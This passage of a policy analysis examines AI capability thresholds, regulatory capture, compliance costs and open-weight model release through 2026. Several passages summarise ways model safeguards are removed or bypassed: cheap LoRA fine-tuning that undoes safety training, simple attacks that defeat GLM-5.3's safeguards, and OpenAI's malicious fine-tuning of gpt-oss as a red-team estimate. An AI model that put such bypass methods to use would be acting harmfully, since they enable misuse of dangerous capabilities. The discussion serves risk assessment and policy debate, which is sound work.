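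LawAI argued in its comments on California's policy report that every threshold will become obsolete, so governments must be able to update definitions quickly and easily. A skeptic will notice that rules that are easy to update are also easy to tighten. To guard against this, a legislature could let officials raise a threshold on their own but require its own approval to lower one. SB 53 gives officials even less power, since a state department can only recommend changes to the law's definitions and the legislature must vote on them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also warned that rules based on training computation could soon be out of date, and proposed regulating the developer instead of the model.

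Another safeguard is a clause that forbids officials to interpret a rule as granting a licensing power. The federal order of June 2026 contains such a clause, which directly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about licensing. It is weaker than a statute because a later president can replace the order. It also does not cover every way that rules could expand. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that courts and regulators might use training computation as a proxy for risk under existing law, even without a formal threshold.

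Stricter rules could also become cheaper to follow. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. This would help little with a pause, because the burden of a pause is lost time.

Few skeptics have said that such limits would win their support. The closest test came in August 2024, when amendments to SB 1047 limited officials' power to extend the law. Ng had distrusted that power, but he still celebrated the veto. The limits were not enough to win him over, but he had other objections, so his worry about ever stricter rules may still have been sincere.

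In April 2025, Thierer instead proposed in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* that Congress block premature AI regulation during a "learning period". *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) then explained the House's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Like a sunset clause, the moratorium had a time limit, but its default was the opposite, because states would have had to wait before they could regulate.

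Libertarians have been friendlier to commitments that aren't legally binding. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called a voluntary commitment between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left questions open.

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, was puzzled that writers who wanted narrow rules against catastrophic AI risks kept opposing actual bills that contained them. Salib is himself skeptical of AI regulation in general. His latest example was Frazier. Some of this opposition could come from fear that the legislature won't stop at one narrow rule. That explanation would be more convincing if these writers said which limits on later tightening would lead them to support a bill.

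## Do thresholds protect the largest AI companies?

A rule that never tightens can still do harm if only a few companies can afford to follow it. Skeptics often call this regulatory capture, meaning that firms shape the rules that cover them to their own advantage. The term combines two claims. The first is that leading AI companies exaggerate the danger because they want rules that keep rivals out. The second is that such rules favor large companies whatever anyone intended, because a small firm pays much the same compliance costs out of a far smaller budget. Either claim could be true without the other, since a company that sincerely fears the danger could ask for a law that ruins its competitors, and a law sought to keep rivals out could barely affect them.

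*Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a conservative column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board. The airlines won such control over the Board that in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a major long-distance airline. The Board could keep a newcomer out by refusing permission. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require permission to build a model, so any protection they give large companies must come from compliance costs or the wording of the rules.

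### The charge of motive

In October 2023, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. The same month, Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. In June 2023, Marc Andreessen had compared AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported for profit. He cast the AI executives who were asking for regulation as the bootleggers, though his analogy allowed that other supporters of regulation were sincere.

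The best-known version came two years later from David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI. Replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said it was principally responsible for a rush of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

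Anthropic's chief executive gave a more specific reply a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them worked with Anthropic. This is a good answer about start-ups that buy access to Claude, but it barely addresses those that want to train a competing model.

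Other investors and executives took sides, and those who had invested in Anthropic did not all defend it. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys", while Elon Musk, who ran a rival lab, endorsed Sacks. Joe Lonsdale, who had also invested in Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favored could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026).

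*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the dispute resumed in August 2026. After another investor criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that the company tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks, who had left his White House post, responded that an AI regulatory agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval.

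Some people who fear AI also say that safety frameworks serve regulatory capture, but they worry that a company which persuades governments to adopt its own framework can keep building dangerous models with official approval. They think the rules are too weak, whereas Sacks thinks they are too burdensome for any company but Anthropic.

### What would compliance cost?

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but analysts have tried to estimate what these rules would cost. The few published figures are all rough. The European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, contains no estimate. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code says only that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

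The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the Act then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it budgeted €362,500 for five extra staff to run internal evaluations for three months, about €101,000 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was roughly €820,000, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment.

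The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, concluded that these costs were negligible. Its figures also support the critics' claim about the rules' effect. The larger model cost 33 times as much to build as the smaller one but only 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance, so compliance added 19 times as large a share to the smaller model's building cost. The estimate assumed that every developer already had a team trying to break its own models. This was reasonable for the companies that could train such models in 2023, but a newcomer might have to hire that team first.

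The available estimate for the RAISE Act comes from a critic. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the June 2025 bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. An earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), gives hourly rates that can be used to convert these hours into dollar costs. The rates range from $56.40, a blended wage for clerical, compliance and legal staff, to $395, the market rate for a contract software engineer.

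The table applies those figures to a developer that spends $1 billion a year and a start-up that spends $20 million. Hours of work don't include the computing power needed for tests, so the last row uses the invented $5 million evaluation budget from the earlier cost estimate.

| First-year cost | How calculated | Share of a $1 billion budget | Share of a $20 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 1,070 hours at $56.40 | 0.006% | 0.3% |
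| $1.1 million | 2,810 hours at $395 | 0.11% | 5.5% |
| $5 million | Invented evaluation budget | 0.5% | 25% |

In every row, the start-up's share is 50 times the large developer's because its budget is one-fiftieth the size. Whether the difference matters depends on the cost. A start-up could easily pay the cost in the first row, but the one in the last row might put it out of business.

It is hard to say which estimate of compliance costs is closest to the truth. When the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for advanced models, its estimate worked out to 333 hours a year for each of up to 15 companies, or about $19,000 per company at the lowest hourly rate. Trade groups objected that this was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the annual cost at between $570,000 and $815,500, at least 30 times as much. Estimates generated by language models ranged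 from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. Rinehart called all such estimates "heroic".

### Who pays after the exemptions?

The $20 million start-up would have no obligations under either state law today. Both laws set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, and *SB 53 FAQs* put the cost of a training run that large in the high tens of millions of dollars, several times the start-up's budget. The New York law also excludes companies that only build products on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

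Cheaper computing will eventually bring smaller developers over that line, but the revenue test will still spare them most of the work. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer that has trained a large enough model but earns $500 million or less must publish a short report with each new model, giving such details as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Amodei was therefore slightly wrong to describe these companies as exempt, though they don't have to write a safety framework or publish assessments of catastrophic risk. The legislature originally set the revenue line at $100 million and raised it in response to the bill's opponents.

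Among the companies that owe the full duties, the smaller ones still pay proportionally more. For a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, compliance costs of $5 million would be 1% of revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, according to Kahn, so the same costs would be less than 0.01% of its revenue. But 1% of revenue is unlikely to keep anyone out of a business where one training run costs many times more than $5 million. So although fixed costs do weigh more on smaller companies, the claim that these two laws have the effect of protecting the largest ones is mostly wrong.

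A small developer has more reason to worry about future rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York lets regulators write rules that affect how its law works.

A rule that required costly safeguards or a pause would affect competition differently from one that required only paperwork and testing, and the effect would change over time. The leading company would normally reach a capability threshold first, and its rivals could catch up while it stopped to build the safeguards. Once it had built them, every follower would have to meet the same standard, probably with less money. Amodei's claim that such rules slow the leading companies could therefore be true of a threshold at first, and Sacks's claim that they protect those companies could be true of the same threshold a few years later.

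### Did large companies ask for these rules?

If conditional rules protect large companies, those companies should want them. The table compares five developers' positions on two California bills and the European Code of Practice.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | EU Code of Practice (2025) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Signed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Did not endorse; welcomed it after signing |
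| Google | Opposed | Signed | Did not endorse |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused to sign | Did not endorse; later called it a positive step |
| xAI | Elon Musk, its founder, supported it | Signed only the safety chapter | Did not endorse |

SB 1047 provides the strongest evidence, because it would have imposed the heaviest duties and so raised the highest barrier to new competitors. Three of the five companies opposed it. Their signatures on the Code are weaker evidence of enthusiasm, since the AI Act already bound them and signing was a convenient way to show that they complied. Shen and Lim write in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that industry lobby groups remained opposed to SB 53.

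Anthropic fits the theory better than the others, though not very well. It asked legislators to weaken SB 1047 before supporting it, and even then Amodei told the governor that the company was "not certain" the benefits outweighed the costs, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. Anthropic also proposed exempting small rivals from the next bill. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", so critics may have helped bring about the exemption by making that accusation. The exemption doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives were pure, but it did give up the advantage over small rivals that the company was supposedly seeking.

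A defender of the theory could reply that large companies fight rules that are expensive to follow and accept cheap ones, hoping to head off anything stricter. That describes OpenAI and Meta quite well, but LeCun, Ng and Sacks alleged nearly the opposite, that leading companies were using fear to bring about regulation.

### Who writes the threshold?

A company can also gain from a rule it didn't ask for if it helps write the rule. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Established companies have created most of those practices, so a newcomer that grows past $500 million in revenue will have to explain its framework by reference to its competitors' methods. This burden is mild because the law lets each developer choose its own thresholds, but it would be much heavier if a regulator made one company's thresholds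 the standard for everyone.

In October 2026, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company took this threshold directly from California law.

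That law, California's SB 53, uses the numbers to define the risks that a company must assess and describe, whereas the draft would use them to limit when the government could act. Someone might consider 50 casualties a sensible threshold for requiring a written assessment but not a sensible minimum for stopping a release.

Safety advocates objected most. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, complained that a developer would choose its own evaluator, and that the government would probably depend on that evaluator for information. Cimino answered that the power to halt a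 model needed safeguards against abuse, and said the company was willing to reconsider the threshold.

This is some evidence of a company shaping rules to suit itself. But a high threshold for government action would protect small developers as much as it would protect Anthropic, and skeptics worried about false triggers might prefer it to the stricter bill.

Agreements among the leading AI companies seem more likely than thresholds to entrench them. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supported regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *How to Govern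 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

None of these writers is a risk skeptic like those who fought SB 1047, but their worry is better supported than the charge that SB 53 was a barrier to start-ups. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and the leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. But a joint agreement is also the natural remedy if no company can risk slowing down alone.

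### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Laws could avoid burdening small firms by basing coverage entirely on the developer's size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording for a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

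Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case is unrelated to capture. They argue that training computation is hard to define, since lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed runs or the computation used to generate training data. A law that applied only once a model showed dangerous abilities would have a worse flaw, because it would reward developers for not looking for them. Under their proposal, a large developer might instead have to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in its models. The law would cover the developer whatever it found, so it would gain nothing by not looking. Capability thresholds could still determine what the developer had to do next. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify those duties, but they mention possibilities ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

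The proposal deals well with the cost objection. A $5 million compliance bill would be at most 0.5% of a covered company's research spending, and start-ups would pay nothing. A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts to be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

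The proposal partly confirms the objection, because its premise is that rules fit for the largest developers could crush small ones. It also creates a new risk of regulatory capture. A regulator that supervises so few companies would depend on them for information and perhaps for staff, much as the Civil Aeronautics Board dealt with a handful of airlines. Unlike the Board, it would have no power over newcomers until they had grown very large. But big companies do not always welcome special supervision. The insurer MetLife sued to overturn its designation as a risk to the American financial system, and won in 2016.

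Because the law would spare small developers, it wouldn't cover a dangerous model that one of them had built. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might spread well beyond the largest companies, and that they have no "very good answer" for that case. They suggest investing heavily in defenses and warn that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. A capability threshold that applied to every developer would cover those models, but the start-up with $20 million would have to pay for the same safeguards as Anthropic.

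## Do thresholds discourage open-weight release?

A start-up that cannot afford Anthropic's safeguards could in principle raise more money. A developer that publishes its weights has a harder problem, because most of those safeguards stop working once other people hold the model. If a rule requires these protections for release, that developer may never be able to release its model. LeCun and Mozilla feared that SB 1047 would have this effect.

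### Which safeguards survive publication?

Nobody can recall published weights, and people who run a model on their own computers decide for themselves which protections to keep.

| Safeguard | Model offered as a service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works unless a user finds a way around it | Anyone can train the refusals away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer runs them | Each user can switch them off |
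| Watching for misuse and closing accounts | Developer sees the requests | Developer sees nothing |
| Repairing or withdrawing the model | Takes effect for everyone | Old copies stay in use |
| Removing dangerous material before training | Works in part | Still works in part, unless someone trains the material back in |

Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests is cheap to undo. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor to undo the safety training of Meta's largest chat model at the time.

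Karnofsky saw several problems with the last row, removing relevant text from the training data. A developer may not find all of that text, and removing it may make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. The removal also has to happen before a long and expensive training run, whereas the trigger for an if-then commitment usually comes from testing a model that already exists. The developer would then have to pay for the training again to use the one safeguard that still works after the weights are released.

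The designers did not agree on where the threshold for open models should be. Karnofsky saw a case for keeping a model closed once it could coach a novice in making weapons. But because open models have especially large benefits, he thought some risks might justify tighter security for closed models without justifying an end to open release. Hubinger had reassured supporters of open release that they could keep releasing models below the thresholds. When a reader asked whether open and closed models would face the same thresholds, he said they should not, because some dangers, such as biological misuse, are much worse with open models.

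Both have a point. A given ability can do more harm in an open model, which is a reason to set the threshold lower, but forbidding publication is more burdensome than adding a filter, which is a reason to set it higher. Hubinger's clarification did weaken his reassurance, since open models would reach their threshold before closed ones.

The same reader noticed that Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only what someone could do with a model through additional training that used existing techniques and cost less than 1% of the original run. Published weights stay available for years while techniques improve, so such a test would probably underestimate what people eventually do with them.

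### The case for publishing anyway

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, gave the fullest early defense of open models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Like Ng, he argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a law that demands such a guarantee has to keep the weights from the public and leave people with only a narrow, supervised service.

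Howard argued that if only some people had the full model, their lead would grow, because they could study it, modify it and use it to build a better one. Others would try to steal the weights or train a new model, which he thought would cost about $100 million, an amount any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. The technology would then end up with the rich and the unscrupulous. Howard preferred to give everyone access because he thought most people would use it to create things and to protect one another. He wanted the law to punish harmful uses and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

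Howard was writing two months before Anthropic published its policy, and he was criticizing a proposal to license the most advanced models. Some of his criticism doesn't apply to a threshold that exempts weaker models, but his main worry still does, and it grows with the power of the technology. He thinks open access matters most if AI becomes extremely capable, which is when a capability threshold would end it. Better evidence about weapons would therefore not settle this disagreement.

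Howard was less convincing about defense. He argued that if AI can find a weakness for an attacker, it can find the same weakness for a defender, but finding a weakness is often much easier than repairing it. He granted that if desktop DNA printers turned out to be dangerous, securing all of them would be "a big job", though a smaller one than restricting the world's computers.

An episode in 2026 illustrates the argument about power. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told senior White House officials in June that it had found a way around the safeguards of Fable, an Anthropic model. The White House then placed export controls covering all foreign nationals on Fable and its sister model Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both because the rule was so complicated to follow. No government could have taken published weights away from their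 users like this, which makes open models dangerous in the wrong hands but also protects people who depend on them.

### Compared with what?

Other defenders of open models asked for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to measure it. An analyst first identifies a specific threat, then describes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defenses deal with it. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk open models add, estimates how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties in the analysis.

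Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the method to studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and concluded that existing research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added. This criticism was fair, because a study in which people get alarming information from a model shows little unless another group tries to get the same information from a search engine. But insufficient research does not show that the added risk is small, and developers have to make release decisions before the research is complete.

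Judging each release by its marginal risk can also let risk build up over repeated releases. Suppose the best open model gives a malicious novice a 2% chance of making a weapon, and each new release raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. None of the first seventeen releases adds as much as one percentage point, so each looks acceptable compared with the one before. But the seventeenth takes the chance past 10%, Karnofsky's example of a threshold. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, would avoid this.

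Publishers of weights also worry about liability for copies that other people modify, as the dispute over derivative models in SB 1047 showed. A company that sells access can show a court that it monitored misuse and closed accounts, while a publisher can point only to what it did before release. Howard responded that toolmakers should not be liable for what others do with a general-purpose tool. A narrower rule could hold publishers responsible only for modifications that a competent tester would have tried. That would still be hard on a university group, which might have the money to train a modest model but not to do thorough adversarial testing.

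### Did attacks on open source create a movement?

In 2024 Richard Ngo argued that safety advocates' hostility to open release had hurt them politically. He said it had helped turn effective accelerationism from scattered anonymous accounts into an organized force, and might lead to a White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. One critic replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought AI rules anyway. Ngo answered that people can have a motive to fight without being organized to do so, and said Silicon Valley had disagreed with the Democrats for years before it began to push back politically.

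Ngo's evidence was mostly personal. He had met principled libertarians whom SB 1047 had pushed toward the accelerationists, and had seen accelerationist flags that dared the authorities to "come and take" graphics processors. When asked for more evidence, he could not think of any that others could easily check. The flags also suggest anger about controls on computing hardware, a separate issue from published weights. Ngo is probably right that the dispute won accelerationists some allies, but companies with money at stake had their own reasons to organize.

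He advised people who mainly expect disaster from large companies or governments to leave open source alone, even if that left some of the risk unaddressed. California's later experience fits this advice. SB 53 had no ban on release and met much less resistance than SB 1047, though it was also milder in other ways.

### The conditional policy that open-source advocates welcomed

In his 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) what the government should do about open weights. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA advised against restricting them at that time. It recommended that the government collect evidence about their risks, compare that evidence with agreed indicators, and be ready to restrict access if the indicators showed enough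 danger. The NTIA's test was marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add compared with closed models and older technology.

The NTIA's policy was an if-then policy, although the NTIA left the triggering condition to be defined later. Open-source advocates generally welcomed it in the same summer that many of them were fighting SB 1047. Their reaction supports the prediction by designers of if-then commitments that people will accept a condition they do not expect to be met.

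This was an easy test, however, because the NTIA's plan required the government to do the monitoring and created no new liability. It would have put almost no burden on developers unless the evidence came to support restrictions. Advocates may also have been applauding the advice against restrictions with little regard for the rest.

The order behind the report ended in January 2025, but federal monitoring continued. In September 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, published an assessment of the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

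### Attacking a model before publishing it

OpenAI showed how a threshold could be compatible with open release. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Sam Altman had postponed the release a month earlier for more safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights back.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers tried to make the company's own model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as possible through what they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write code and solve hacking puzzles. They then compared the altered versions with other open and closed models.

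Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold for biology and cybersecurity. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance what was available.

The tests addressed the most obvious flaw in judging an open model only by its released, safety-trained version. In this case, the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to publish. Open-source advocates seldom mention this when they describe thresholds as bans. But the result covers only two dangers and the training methods OpenAI knew in 2025. It is also weak evidence about smaller developers, few of whom could afford a comparable attack on their own models.

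### Has a threshold ever stopped a release?

There is no clear public case of a model reaching a threshold and a company therefore withholding weights it would otherwise have published. Anthropic has one of the most detailed safety frameworks, but it has never published the weights of its main models, so the framework cannot be the reason they are private.

Meta is the harder case because it had released the weights of its Llama models and then turned toward closed ones. Its safety framework allows it to withhold a dangerous model. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He did not name any model that had reached a threshold. Meta was also spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers at the time, which gave it a commercial reason to stop sharing the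 resulting models with competitors.

Commercial motives push both for and against open weights. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that companies which publish weights "still make money in a number of ways". The Chinese company Moonshot AI continues to sell subscriptions and access to its Kimi models, and it released the weights of Kimi K3 under a restrictive license, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Lawfare repeated a claim by an Axios source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. If that is true, a company that argues for limits on open weights may be worried about terrorists, cheaper competitors, or both.

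Several large releases in late 2026 suggest that thresholds have not stopped publication. Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon, which has its own safety framework, released Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Releasing a model weaker than those already on sale may not test how far a company's framework restrains it.

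Moonshot came closer to the limit and changed its model. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Filtering training data is the safeguard that still works after the weights are published, and Moonshot did it early enough to be practical, but the effect was modest.

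Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledge in 2024, but its model GLM-5.3 was easy to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but whatever the test results, anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards.

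### DeepSeek's moving threshold

In December 2026 DeepSeek, one of the best-known publishers of open weights, adopted a threshold for its releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | How the model compares | Condition for publishing weights |
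|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, stricter safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Forbidden without a documented margin of safety |

DeepSeek tests candidates for open release without the filters it uses on its own website. At L2, it also prefers safeguards that keep working after publication and considers releasing the model in stages, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy is an if-then commitment for open weights from a company that still intends to publish them, so it is good evidence that such commitments can be combined with open release.

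It also turns marginal risk into a rule, so it has the weakness described earlier. After Zhipu published GLM-5.3, a DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking would presumably have qualified for L1, however much damage it could do. A careless release by one company can therefore loosen the rule for a more careful company. DeepSeek also records each model's cumulative contribution to risk, which could expose the problem, but the tiers depend on marginal risk.

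### Does a delay help?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that any limit on open release would be temporary. She distinguishes tracking the most advanced models from keeping a particular ability out of circulation. The most advanced models become more expensive to train each year, so governments can watch the few companies that build them. But the cost of reaching any particular ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Controls on that ability would have to cover ever more people and would become less effective.

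Toner still supports modest delays to open release, because they lengthen the "adaptation buffer" between the first closed model with an ability and the first open one. Society can use that time to repair software, screen orders for dangerous DNA and prepare medicines. On this view, a capability threshold for open weights can be useful without being permanent, which partly answers the fear of a ban.

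The buffer has shortened. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues described similar abilities in GLM-5.3.

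That head start is useful to programmers, who can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but it would be far too short for developing a new vaccine or replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, suggested that the agencies had already stopped relying on restricted access and no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from attackers.

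### Did open-source advocates come to accept a limit?

In May 2024 the economist Samuel Hammond predicted that within two years, frontier models would cross capability thresholds beyond which even many open-source advocates would agree they were too dangerous to publish. But he thought no major open model had yet been dangerous, and that restricting cheap or widely available abilities was pointless in a free society.

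He was right about the models, if Mythos Preview counts, since it appeared a month before his deadline. Whether he was right about the advocates is harder to judge. One of the most prominent is Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. In April 2026, its *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* conceded that an open model at the level of Mythos was a "more nuanced" case than earlier alarms, but it did not join the call for restrictions.

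By the autumn Lambert was arguing that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A rush of critical software vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his claim but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He described how the research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to lure people to the site, so a working exploit is only one step toward harm.

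Lambert has changed his tone but is still far from accepting a threshold. The developers have moved further in that direction than the commentators. Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability, and DeepSeek wrote down conditions under which it would not publish. Both acted after Hammond's deadline, and both had reasons besides safety to look responsible, since American officials were accusing them of copying American models. Hammond's forecast was therefore more accurate about the actions of open-weight companies than about the statements of open-source advocates.

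## Which skeptics accepted conditional rules, and why?

The designers of if-then commitments predicted that people who doubted the danger from AI would accept a conditional rule because they expected its trigger never to fire. Between 2023 and 2026, several doubters and technology optimists proposed or accepted conditional rules. But they may have done so because they had started to worry, because the rule demanded very little of them, or because its measures seemed useful whether or not the danger was real. The prediction held only where a doubter accepted a serious consequence because it seemed remote.

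### The scholars' blueprint

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and fifteen other academics published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted any far-reaching law to rest on strong evidence of the risk it addressed. The group included Narayanan; Li, who had opposed the bill; and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks.

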